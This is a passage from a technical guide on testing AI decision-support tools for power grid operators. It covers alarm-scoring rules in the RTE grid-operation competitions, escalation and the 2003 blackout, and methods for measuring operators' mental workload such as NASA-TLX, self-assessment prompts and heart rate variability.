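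No one appears to have published a controlled experiment with grid operators on explanations under time pressure. Until a test that deliberately includes wrong advice shows otherwise, it is safest to assume that an explanation makes operators more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Showing evidence for and against several options

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a different approach, called evaluative AI. The tool presents evidence for and against several actions and the person decides, instead of the tool recommending one action and justifying it. For the overload on line 2, it might show that opening line 5 is free and fast but depends on line 6, while redispatch costs money and takes nine minutes but works whether or not line 6 is in service. GridOptions applies this idea. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect it to make operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or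 too little, because they use their own expertise to compare options rather than just accept or reject a recommendation.

A hospital case study gives the idea some support. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Adde and colleagues, 2025) reports on an 18-month study of the development of an AI system that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The clinicians did not need detailed explanations of how the system worked. They trusted it when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments. However, this is evidence about trust, which can increase without decisions improving.

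The approach also takes time. There seem to be no measured figures for grid operators, but the time budget allows a rough estimate. If an operator needs 40 seconds to read the evidence on each option, three options take two minutes, leaving two minutes, enough for one simulation check. With a single recommendation and a 40-second explanation, the operator could run two checks, one on the recommendation and one on an alternative. The evidence for and against each option therefore has to be good enough to replace a simulation. If it all comes from the same outdated data, it may be wrong for every option, and comparing three options may give the operator a false sense of having checked them.

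In a shorter version, operators could enter the first action that comes to mind and ask only for the evidence on it. Reading the evidence and running a simulation would take 130 seconds, which leaves time to simulate one other option. Testers can compare this version with the full display and with a single recommendation, using the same seeded errors and four-minute limit, by counting how many operators order a sound action in time. The best format may depend on the deadline. When a forecast shows congestion several hours ahead, operators have time to read for two minutes and compare every option.

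## Testing escalation between the AI, the operator and other people

An operator who sees that the tool's advice is wrong may still be unable to solve the problem alone, and then has to escalate it by calling a supervisor, a neighbouring operator or the reliability coordinator. The operator can also take a faulty tool out of use and return to manual procedure. The AI tool can escalate too, by warning the operator or handing a decision back. Any of these steps can come too late, and warnings and calls can come so often that people stop taking them seriously.

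### How the 2021 competition modelled attention

An AI agent that runs the grid under supervision has to warn the operator before it meets a situation it can't handle. In 2021, the French transmission company RTE ran a competition on this problem. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) explain the rules in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, which is also the competition's name. Entrants submitted agents that ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day, and a week ended early if any customers lost power.

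At each step, the agent could switch lines, rearrange substations or change generation. It could also raise an alarm to signal that it had little confidence in its own actions. When it did, it had to name one of three areas as the source of the trouble.

No operators took part. The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a number, the attention budget *α*, which fell with every alarm and recovered slowly:

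*α*(*t* + 1) = *α*(*t*) − *κ* if the agent raises an alarm

*α*(*t* + 1) = *α*(*t*) + *μ* otherwise

Each alarm used *κ* = 1 unit of the budget, which grew by 1.5 a day (*μ* = 1.5/288 per step) up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in a row, but once the budget was empty it had to wait 16 hours to raise another.

An alarm counted only if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before a blackout. The organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal, to give an operator time for a proper study. If *L* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, the agent received

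alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − *L*| / 25) × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. If several alarms counted, the agent kept the best score. A week without a blackout earned 100 points, and a blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. The total score was

score = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating cost score

The printed formula does not match the published results. For an alarm 20 minutes ahead, it gives 40 points in the right area and 27 in the wrong one, but the winner received 42.7. Squaring the fraction fits all the published scores and gives 100 × (1 − 0.36) × 0.67, or about 43, for this alarm. The scoring therefore penalized small timing errors less than the printed formula suggests.

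### What the agents achieved

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts preceded by a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid alarms that named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The row on areas, which follows from the individual scores, shows the weakest result. In eight of nine cases, the alarm would have sent an operator to the wrong part of the grid. Most of the alarms that were too late came soon after the opponent disconnected a high-voltage line.

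Most alarms also did not precede a blackout. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and predicted five blackouts in time. The rules did little to discourage frequent alarms, because a week without a blackout earned 100 points regardless of how many the agent raised. Some alarms that weren't followed by a blackout may still have been reasonable, since an agent can avoid a blackout even when the risk was real.

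The winner's agent looked up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would clear the overload. The runner-up's agent reacted to overloads more readily and used up its alarm budget sooner. In one January week, it used its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and then made a long series of switching actions with no alarms left. The winner's agent got past the same point with four actions, and when it failed later that week, it still had enough budget for a valid alarm.

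Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules. One rule raised an alarm whenever a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios when the agent did nothing, but in only 10 when a capable agent was acting, because it often raised alarms about problems that the agent then solved. A second rule also simulated the loss of further lines, which raised the figures to 21 and 13. Useful warnings therefore need to be based on what the agent can fix as well as the state of the grid.

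Testers can measure operators' attention instead of modelling it. They could have operators take over from an agent 35, 20 or 10 minutes before a simulated blackout and count how many prevent it. If most succeed with 20 minutes' notice, the agent can wait longer before raising an alarm and will raise fewer needless ones.

### A price for needless alerts

Random line losses made it very hard for agents to predict the moment of a blackout. For the 2023 competition, RTE asked an easier question, which Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, describes. Agents had to raise an alert when they expected that they might not cope with a line failure in the next hour. The simulation program Grid2Op includes a reward for training agents to do this, with these default values:

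| After the loss of a line | Alert beforehand | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps the grid running for an hour | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout within the hour | +2 | −10 |

If *q* is the probability of a blackout after the line fails, an alert has an average value of 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1, and staying silent has an average value of (1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*. An alert is the better choice when *q* is above 1/7, or about 14%. A company that is more concerned about needless alerts, or less concerned about blackouts, would choose other values and get a different threshold.

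The earlier alarm reward in Grid2Op works only in simulations with an attention budget, while the alert reward does not check for one. An agent with a budget may have no alarm left when it needs one. If the agent is only penalized for alerts, it can still raise them for many lines at once during a storm, when the operator has the least time to read them.

Artelys won the 2023 competition because it scored higher on alerts than the runner-up. The scoring code of Grid2Op (2023) weights grid operation at 60%, alerts at 25% and use of renewable energy at 15%. The runner-up did slightly better on operation and clearly better on renewables, but Artelys scored 61 on alerts against 49 and finished ahead by less than one point overall.

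Researchers have since trained separate programs to predict when an agent will fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) used about 40,000 failures by three agents to predict blackouts 25, 15 or 5 minutes ahead. It distinguished imminent failure from survival with 87% accuracy. Under the 2021 rules, a warning five minutes ahead would be too late for an operator. False alarms could also be frequent. If the program wrongly predicted failure in 13% of safe situations and checked every five minutes, it would raise about 37 false alarms on a day with no failures.

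The open-source project AINETUS now includes functions that predict an agent's failure and estimate its uncertainty, according to a February 2026 presentation at LF Energy. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that GridOptions, the tool in use in a control room, works only in the mode where the operator keeps full control, so it has no decisions to hand back. Testers can still check whether such a tool warns operators when its advice is unreliable.

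### Calling another person

Control rooms use three-part communication to catch misheard instructions. One person gives an instruction, the listener repeats it, and the first person confirms that the repetition is correct. If a reliability coordinator orders 50 megawatts of load shedding and the operator repeats "15 megawatts", the coordinator can correct the figure before anyone acts. NERC's communication standard, COM-002-4, requires this routine for spoken operating instructions between two people, though the repetition does not have to be word for word.

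NERC defines an operating instruction as a command to change or preserve the state of the grid's equipment, and excludes discussion of general information and options. The rule that recipients must repeat instructions back therefore doesn't cover many escalation calls. If an operator tells the coordinator "We may have lost our alarms", the coordinator does not have to repeat it, because it is not a command. Testers should check whether the recipient understood the message in these calls too, by asking them afterwards what the problem was.

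Operators also need to know which decisions they can make without calling anyone. NERC's standard for transmission operators requires them to act to keep their area reliable, which can include shedding load. They must also carry out a reliability coordinator's instruction to shed load unless it is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. An operator who first phones a manager for permission may lose minutes on a call that the procedure does not require. Testers should include a scenario in which load shedding is the only remedy left and record whether operators order it without asking for permission.

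Operators who have the authority to shed load may still hesitate to use it, because cutting off thousands of customers is hard to defend if no blackout follows. After the 2003 blackout, the joint US-Canadian task force recommended that operators who shed load under approved guidelines be protected from liability and retaliation. An AI tool could make operators more hesitant, because anyone who sheds load when the tool shows no danger has to justify going against it.

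### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The trouble began in Ohio, in the area of the company FirstEnergy, where the alarm software had stopped working without any indication on the operators' screens. The software did not use AI, but a tool that sorts alarms or warns of dangerous contingencies could fail in the same way. The task force's final report, published in 2004, gives this sequence:

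| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's operators receive their last valid alarm. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it. |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and an automatic message alerts the computer staff. |
| 15:05 | The first of three important 345-kilovolt lines fails after touching a tree. |
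| 15:08 | The computer staff finish restarting the server, but do not ask the operators whether alarms are working. |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The other two lines fail. |
| 15:42 | Operators and computer staff discuss the alarm failure. |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the outages spread beyond Ohio. |

For almost an hour and a half, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order. The neighbour's call could have corrected this mistake, but it conflicted with what they saw on their screens. The computer staff knew about the server problem from 14:41 but did not tell the operators, who therefore had no reason to check the grid by other means.

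The reliability coordinator, MISO, could not help much either. One of its staff had switched off the automatic runs of the state estimator to fix a data problem and forgot to switch them back on. MISO's analysis was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the outages began to spread. MISO and the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, also lacked joint procedures for handling a violation that one saw in the other's area.

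The task force calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. When the operators discussed the alarm failure at 15:42, they had 24 minutes left to do this. An earlier call from the computer staff would have given them up to an hour more.

Control rooms can now monitor their software more closely. For example, Anderson and colleagues show a summary display with the status of real-time tools such as contingency analysis. Such a display helps only if it checks that the tools are actually working. In 2003, the restarted server appeared to be running normally while its alarm function was still frozen. A better check is to send a harmless test alarm through the whole system every few minutes and warn the operator if it does not arrive.

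### Taking a faulty tool out of use

The tool keeps running after an operator overrides one recommendation, so its next mistake may affect a colleague who doesn't know about the first. To take the tool out of use, an operator has to recognise that the fault is more than a single error, switch the tool off or mark it as unavailable, tell the others and continue with the manual procedure. If the tool can act on the grid, the operator also has to find out what it has already done. An agent that was switched off after opening line 5, the first of two steps, may have left the grid in a worse state than before.

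Testers should measure how long each of these steps takes, especially the time until the operator completes the first manual check of the grid. They should also look at what happens later in the shift, such as whether the operator mentions the fault at handover and whether anyone uses the tool again before it is repaired.

How well escalation to the operator works depends on whether operators can still do the job by hand. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, warn that persuasive recommendations could lead operators to rely too heavily on a tool and gradually lose their expertise, with potentially catastrophic consequences when it fails. They recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. A company can check for this loss by running the same kind of manual exercise before the tool goes live and once a year afterwards. If operators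 take four minutes to find a sound redispatch in the first year and seven in the third, they can no longer resolve an overload by hand when they have only six minutes.

### Measures of escalation

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to escalate | Time of the call or warning − time when the need for it first became visible | Testers have to decide when the need was visible. |
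| Right recipient | Escalations that first reached someone able to act / all escalations | An operator may have had no way of knowing that the usual contact was unavailable. |
| Completeness of the handover | Required facts the recipient understood / all required facts | It treats trivial and vital facts alike. |
| Missed escalations | Cases that needed escalation but got none in time / all cases that needed it | Experts may disagree about which cases needed it. |
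| Needless escalations | Cases escalated without need / all cases that did not need it | A cautious call can be sensible even if nothing comes of it. |

The time to escalate means little without a deadline. If an overload must be gone within 15 minutes, the redispatch takes nine and the recipient needs three to understand the problem, the operator has to call within

15 − 9 − 3 = 3 minutes

A better handover can relax this limit. If the recipient understands the problem in one minute, the operator has five minutes before the call.

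To score how complete a handover is, testers can list in advance the facts it should include: what failed, which limit the grid is exceeding, the deadline, what the operator has already done, which tools are not working and what the operator wants from the recipient. An operator who passes on five of these six facts scores 83%, but if the missing fact is that the alarms have failed, the recipient may trust a display that no longer works. Testers should therefore decide beforehand which facts are vital and fail any handover that omits one.

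An escalation test should measure both missed and needless calls, just as an override test should measure both kinds of mistake, because an operator who calls about everything will never miss a case. Before the test begins, experienced operators who are not taking part should decide which scenarios need a call.

Testers also need to know how many alarms each operator receives:

alarms per operator per ten minutes = 10 × alarms received by that operator / minutes observed

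The benchmarks come from process plants such as refineries. The American standard ISA-18.2 treats an average of about one alarm per ten minutes as likely to be acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood, and the target is for floods to take up less than 1% of the time. Under EEMUA 191, a British guide, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with and more than 100 is clearly excessive.

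A grid company can use these figures as a rough guide, but it should not judge a control room by the average alone. If 143 of a day's 144 ten-minute periods have one alarm each and the last has 145, the average is two, but the operator could hardly have read all the alarms in that last period. The benchmarks also do not apply to an AI agent's request to take over. An operator can deal with an ordinary alarm in seconds, while the 2021 competition allowed 35 minutes for studying a single request.

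### A drill with a silent tool

In this invented drill, two operators and a shift supervisor work in a full training simulator, and a tester plays the reliability coordinator by phone. The AI tool sorts alarms and puts the most urgent problem at the top. As in the earlier examples, line 3 is out of service.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A storm hits another part of the grid. Each operator receives 40 alarms in the next ten minutes. |
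| 2 | The tool stops updating. Its last list stays on the screen with an old time stamp, and its status light remains green. |
| 4 | Line 1 fails, and line 2 rises to 134.8% of its limit. The alarm appears in the ordinary alarm list, but not in the tool's. |
| 6 | A neighbouring company phones to ask about unusual power flows. |
| 10 | Last chance to order redispatch, which takes nine minutes. After this, only load shedding remains. |
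| 19 | The 15 minutes for clearing the overload are over. |

The crew succeeds if it meets all of these conditions:

- It orders a sufficient redispatch by minute 10, or sheds enough load to clear the overload by minute 19.
- By minute 12, someone has said aloud that the tool is not working and has taken it out of use, and both operators and the supervisor know.
- By the same minute, the reliability coordinator knows about line 2, the deadline, the remedy and the failed tool.
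- Everyone repeats and confirms each operating instruction, and nobody relies on the tool's old list after its withdrawal.

The second and third deadlines come after minute 10 so that the crew can deal with the overload first. Testers should record redispatch and load shedding separately, because load shedding meets the time limit but leaves customers without power.

A crew that clears the overload without noticing that the tool has stopped has still failed the drill, because it would trust the same frozen list during the next fault. The opposite mistake is to withdraw a tool that works. To test for this, another crew should get the same storm with a working tool that shows no new problem because line 1 stays in service.

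The drill surprises each crew only once. The two operators and their supervisor talk to each other, so their responses count as one result, and a company with five crews gets at most five first attempts. If a crew fails, the log helps explain why. A crew that found the overload but didn't notice the tool's silence may need a test alarm. A crew that missed both may have had too many alarms to read, in which case the next step is to measure its mental workload.

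## Measuring mental workload with ratings and task performance

Forty alarms in ten minutes may keep one operator comfortably busy and overwhelm another. Counting alarms measures the demands of the job, but not how much of an operator's mental capacity those demands take up. Testers can estimate this mental workload by asking operators to rate it, or by giving them a small extra task and timing their responses.

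### Workload, difficulty and stress

Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 of them. Most of the well-known ones combine the demands of the task, the person's effort and the resulting performance. A narrower definition by Wickens needs only a clock:

workload = time required / time available

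Suppose two operators each have six minutes to choose a remedy for the same grid overload. One has seen it before and needs three minutes, a workload of 50%. The other is new and needs five, a workload of 83%. Testers therefore can't judge an operator's workload from the task's difficulty alone. Several easy tasks can also overload an operator if they arrive together.

Stress is a person's psychological and bodily reaction to events, and people can work very hard without it. In *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident*, Hagl, Hunger and colleagues (2026) had 17 air traffic controllers handle simulated traffic in familiar airspace and in sectors for which they held no licence. The controllers rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they had to engage their mental resources. The average rose from 2.79 in familiar sectors to 4.06 in the unfamiliar ones that a planning tool had classified as too demanding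 for them, while the heart signal used to measure stress hardly changed. But each run lasted only about 40 minutes, and prolonged high workload can lead to stress.

### Too little work

Early research concentrated on overload, when demands exceed a person's capacity and cause errors. Underload, or having too little to do, can also harm performance. Many researchers assume that people perform best at a moderate workload. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) cites air traffic control under low to moderate traffic as a reason to study both overload and underload. A tool that handles routine grid congestion could leave an operator with little to do for hours except watch it.

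Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, notes that boredom can make the workload of a monitoring task extremely high, even when the task seems undemanding. If operators report a high workload on a quiet shift, taking more tasks away from them may make it worse.

### The NASA Task Load Index

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. They used several scales because people mean different things by workload, such as time pressure or effort. Operators rate their workload on each scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

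| Scale | What the operator rates | What could cause a high rating on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, calculating and searching | Comparing three redispatch plans while alarms arrive |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | Very little in a control room |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | Six minutes to choose a remedy |
| Performance | Success in the task, from good (0) to poor (100) | Clearing the overload too late |
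| Effort | How hard the operator had to work for that result | Redoing the tool's study by hand |
| Frustration | Insecurity, irritation and stress | Repeated advice that relies on a line out of service |

People make mistakes on the performance scale because a high number means a poor result. NASA's manual warns that this has confused some people. If an operator who did well marks 90 instead of 10, the average of the six ratings rises by 13 points. Testers can catch this mistake by reading the performance rating back to the operator in words.

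Operators can give ratings during a task, after each part of it or at the end. They should practise rating a few tasks beforehand so that they use the scales consistently. If testers don't want to interrupt a long scenario, they can replay a recording afterwards and pause it after each part for the operator to give ratings. The manual reports that in two simulations, these ratings agreed closely with those given during the task.

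In a test with seeded errors, operators should fill in the questionnaire before they learn which advice was wrong. Babaei and colleagues point out that high workload can worsen performance, but failing can also make people feel their workload was higher. An operator who has just learned of an error they missed may therefore give higher workload ratings for the same work.

### Weighted and unweighted scores

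In the original procedure, operators also compare the scales with each other. They see all 15 possible pairs and choose the scale in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The two versions of the overall score are

unweighted score = sum of the six ratings / 6

weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

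Here is an example for one operator after an overload:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | **340** | **15** | **1,110** |

The unweighted score is 340 / 6 = 56.7 and the weighted score is 1,110 / 15 = 74.0. The weighted score is higher because this operator gave the highest ratings to the scales with the largest weights and gave physical demand a weight of zero. Leaving out physical demand would raise the unweighted average to 66, which accounts for more than half of the gap. Both scores describe the same workload, so a company that compared an unweighted score from one test with a weighted score from the next could mistake the 17-point difference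 for a rise in workload.

The choice of version can also change whether a tool appears to reduce workload. If a tool lowered this operator's temporal demand from 90 to 60 but raised frustration from 50 to 80, the unweighted score would stay at 56.7 while the weighted score would fall to 66. Testers should therefore choose the version before the test. If they use weights, they should apply the same ones with and without the tool.

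Current practice favours the unweighted score, which Babaei and colleagues call the recommended approach. They criticise the weights as arbitrary. Anyone whose pairwise comparisons are consistent ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the highest-ranked scale makes up a third of the score and the lowest-ranked one is left out. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions, and the unweighted score was sometimes more sensitive to differences in workload, sometimes less sensitive and sometimes equally sensitive.

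Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed workload ratings that 20 pilots gave after 711 missions. The average workload score was 43.2 without weights and 47.0 with weights that the pilots assigned by a different method. An unweighted average of five scales, which left out physical demand, ranked the missions almost exactly as the full weighted score did (rank correlation 0.97). Part of this agreement is automatic because both scores come from the same ratings.

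Some researchers still use the weights, and NASA still describes the index as a weighted average. According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), researchers who leave them out have cited the time they take and the high correlation, in some cases, between weighted and unweighted scores. As the example shows, the two scores can still differ widely for one operator. The unweighted score is still the better choice for a grid test because operators don't have to make 15 comparisons for each distinct kind of task. But testers should also publish the six ratings separately. In the example of the tool that replaces time pressure with frustration, developers can see what to fix from the separate ratings but not from the unweighted average, which doesn't change.

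Testers should also use the same form of the questionnaire throughout. Wenskovitch and colleagues used scales from 0 to 5 and Viebahn and colleagues used ten-point scales, so the results of these two grid tests are hard to compare. Taylor's *Tipping the Scales* lists inconsistent rounding and the lack of a standard scale design among the common criticisms of the index.

### Ratings during the task

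A single workload rating at the end combines everything that happened, so an operator who gives a 60 may have been moderately busy throughout or may have had 15 quiet minutes followed by two extremely busy ones. Babaei and colleagues describe a model that separates peak, average and accumulated workload. Ratings given afterwards seem to reflect all three, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

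Instantaneous Self-Assessment, a method from air traffic control, records how workload changes over time. A light flashes at the operator's desk, usually every two minutes, and the operator presses one of five buttons:

| Level | Spare capacity | The operator's situation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Falling behind and losing the overall picture |
| 4 | Very little | Less important tasks suffer; can't continue like this for long |
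| 3 | Some | Busy, but in control and able to continue |
| 2 | Ample | More than enough time for everything |
| 1 | Very much | Nothing to do; bored |

The prompt light goes out after 20 seconds without an answer. According to SKYbrary's *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, a reference page on aviation safety, air traffic controllers under heavy pressure stop answering. Testers who ignore unanswered prompts would therefore miss the moments they most need to know about. They should mark each one as possible overload and check the log to see what the operator was doing. The page also recommends using the highest rating rather than the average, because simulations often begin and end with quiet periods that lower the average. It warns that operators may still give a high rating just after a busy period.

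If testers prompt operators every two minutes, they get only about three workload ratings in a six-minute decision window and can miss a short peak between prompts. They can instead tie prompts to events, for example by asking every operator for a rating one minute after line 1 fails.

Prompting people for ratings during a task can disturb their work. Tattersall and Foord (1996), in *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload*, asked people to follow a moving target on a screen. The ratings agreed with those given afterwards, but people followed the target less accurately while they were responding, whether they spoke or pressed a button. In an air traffic simulation described by SKYbrary, performance fell slightly when participants answered with a keyboard but not when they answered aloud. Spoken ratings therefore seem safer for grid operators, except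 when they are on the phone. Testers should still leave prompts out of the trials in which they measure how fast operators override wrong advice.

### Secondary tasks

Operators can keep their main work at the same standard for a while by trying harder, so their results may not show that they are close to their limit. A secondary task can reveal this. Testers add a small side task and tell operators that the main job comes first. The more capacity the main job takes up, the longer operators need to respond to the side task:

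slowing = response time during the main job − response time to the side task alone

Suppose an operator acknowledges a harmless test alarm in two seconds with nothing else to do, in eight seconds while solving an overload without the AI tool, and in five seconds while solving a similar one with it. The added delay falls from six seconds to three, which suggests that the tool leaves the operator more spare capacity. This conclusion holds only if the operator solved both overloads equally well, because otherwise the operator may have answered the alarm faster by neglecting the overload.

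Response times have an advantage over ratings because they have a true zero. A slowing of six seconds is therefore twice as large as one of three, although this does not mean that workload doubled. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, add that response times on a side task may reveal changes in workload even when performance on the main task is stable.

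The best side tasks for a control room already belong to the job, because operators find them natural and don't need to learn them.

| Side task | What testers measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a harmless alarm | Time to acknowledge it | Adds to the alarms the operator has to read |
| Answering a neighbour's routine question by phone | Time to pick up, and whether the answer is right | Hard to break off, and keeps the line busy |
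| Recording a meter reading | Time until the entry | Operators may postpone it even when they have time |
| Pressing a button after a tone | Response time | Artificial, and easy to confuse with a real alarm |

The side task should draw on the same mental resource that testers want to measure. Babaei and colleagues describe the theory that people have several separate mental resources. A driver, for example, can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and watching the road both require vision. An operator studying the tool's display might answer a spoken question promptly but overlook a new alarm on the screen. Testers who used only the spoken question would underestimate how demanding the display is.

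A side task that competes strongly with the main job is also more likely to disturb it. Testers can check by running some trials without the side task. If operators have 90 seconds left after ordering a remedy in those trials, but only 30 when they also have alarms to acknowledge, the side task has changed what the testers wanted to measure. As with ratings during the task, testers have to count unanswered prompts.

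### Does any score mark overload?

No research supports failing a tool because its workload score exceeds a fixed limit, such as 60. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were "a long way" from a useful limit that would apply across different tasks, and Hagl and colleagues still describe such a limit as difficult to quantify.

Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers that found an average score of 42. Another review, covering 1,173 scores, found values from 6.21 to 88.5. Typical scores vary with the field of work, the technology and the region. The operator with a score of 56.7 is above the average of 42, but that score may be normal for the job. None of these figures shows the score at which people start to make dangerous mistakes.

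Even the bottom of the scale is hard to interpret. Two groups who did nothing but wait scored 12.0 and 14.8, so a score near zero, like the one from TenneT, may reflect how people used the scale as well as how little work they had. Babaei and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so the steps on the scale are unequal and a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than 60. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) object to such arithmetic in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*.

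Hagl and colleagues counted a result as acceptable if the average was on the favourable side of the scale. They report that workload was acceptable in every condition, but the average of 4.06 for mental engagement is on the unfavourable side of a scale from 1 to 6. Their other comparison is more informative because each controller also worked in familiar sectors with medium and high traffic, which showed how that person rated normal work.

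Grid testers can do the same. Each operator first completes two scenarios without the tool, one routine and one as busy as the company already accepts. Suppose one operator rates these at 30 and 55, another rates them at 50 and 80, and both rate a grid overload scenario with the tool at 70. The first operator's workload with the tool is well above their rating for the busiest acceptable work, while the second's is still below theirs. A fixed limit of 60 would miss this difference because both ratings exceed it.

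This comparison assumes that operators can cope with their present work. If they already miss alarms in the busy scenario, a tool that adds no workload still leaves them overloaded. Testers therefore need to check performance in the reference scenarios too.

### When ratings and performance disagree

The link between reporting a higher workload and performing worse is weak. Matthews and colleagues list ten comparisons from studies of demanding tasks such as long periods of monitoring and simulated driving. People who reported a higher workload performed significantly worse in only four of them, and the strongest correlation was −0.35. These figures compare different people, and the link may be closer when researchers compare the same person at different times. *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics* (Hertzum, 2022) reviewed 384 papers and found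 only slight to fair associations between workload and error rates or completion times. Workload and these measures rarely moved in opposite directions.

Extra effort partly explains why reported workload can rise without a drop in performance. Hertzum found that people work harder under demanding conditions, which sometimes keeps their performance from dropping. In Hagl and colleagues' study, controllers reported more workload in unfamiliar sectors but caused no safety incidents there. If grid operators perform as well with a tool as without it but report more effort, the tool may still be a problem, because they might not be able to keep up that effort for a 12-hour shift. A longer trial would show whether they can.

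The opposite pattern, lower workload with worse performance, should worry testers more. Operators who accept advice without checking it have less work to do, and will honestly report a lower workload. When a tool lowers workload ratings, testers should therefore look at the log to see whether operators ran fewer study calculations or opened fewer displays, and whether they still caught the seeded errors.

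Workload can also rise while results improve. In one scenario that Wenskovitch and colleagues tested, the loss of a transformer overloaded other equipment. Their participant rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher with the tool, and took about 15 minutes instead of 8, partly because of extra checks on the recommendation. Both solutions removed every violation, but the one with the tool required about half as much intervention in the grid, as measured by the researchers' penalty score. It is uncertain whether the tool caused these differences, because there was only one participant, who had already solved the scenario without it. The better solution would also have slightly missed a 15-minute limit.

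### A lower average and a higher peak

An AI tool can reduce an operator's workload for most of a shift and still increase it at the worst moment. The invented example below divides an hour into six ten-minute periods, with an overload in the last one. Workload is the time required divided by the time available.

| | Work in each of the first five periods | Work in the last period | Average workload | Peak workload |
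|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | 65% | 90% |
| Tool works throughout | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 33% | 50% |
| Tool fails as the overload begins | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 45% | 120% |

When the tool fails, the operator has to do the nine minutes of manual work and spend another three minutes noticing the failure and finding out what the tool had been handling. The operator then has 12 minutes of work to do in ten minutes, although the average workload for the hour is still well below what it would have been without the tool.

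If the tool fails in one of 100 such hours, the average across all 100 stays at about 33%. A company that asked operators to rate their workload at the end of each shift would see a large improvement and might put fewer operators on duty. That would remove the colleague who could have taken over some of the work when the tool failed.

Whether the peak is higher than before depends on the three extra minutes. An operator who has followed the grid closely and sees a clear failure warning may need almost no extra time, and the peak then stays near 90%. An operator who has lost practice may also need more than nine minutes for the manual work itself. Testers can measure the extra time and the manual work time by giving operators comparable overloads without the tool, with a working tool and with a tool that stops just before the overload. They should ask for a separate rating of the minutes after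 the failure, because a rating of the whole hour would also cover 50 easy minutes.

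## Measuring mental workload from the heart, eyes and brain

Ratings and side tasks both take up some of an operator's attention while testers are trying to measure how much is left. Sensors on the body record continuously without requiring the operator to do anything. But they measure workload only indirectly, through signals that also change for other reasons, such as a phone call or a brighter screen. Testers have to rule out these other causes before attributing a change to workload.

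| Signal | Usual change when workload rises | What else changes it | Use in a control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | Falls | Speech, movement, posture, caffeine, age | Comparing periods of about five minutes |
| Pupil size | Grows | Brightness of screens and room, emotion | Difficult with many screens |
| Fixations and scan patterns | Depends on the task | Layout of the displays, stage of the work | Finding out where operators look |
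| Blinks | Fewer during close visual work | Tiredness, speech, dry air | A supplement to other measures |
| Electrical activity of the brain (EEG) | More theta waves, fewer alpha waves | Muscles, eye movements, drowsiness | Mainly simulators |
| Blood oxygen in the brain (near-infrared spectroscopy) | Rises at the front of the brain | Movement, blood flow in the skin | Short sessions |

### Heart rate variability

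The time between heartbeats varies slightly even when a person sits still. Wenskovitch and colleagues note that this variability falls fairly consistently as mental workload rises. Heart rate itself rose in some earlier studies and fell in others. Testers record the variability with an electrocardiogram (ECG), in which electrodes on the skin pick up a sharp electrical peak at each beat. Wenskovitch and colleagues fitted their participant with a chest strap.

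Two measures are common:

SDNN = standard deviation of the intervals between normal beats

RMSSD = square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals

The invented example below compares an operator during quiet monitoring and during an overload.

| | Quiet monitoring | Overload |
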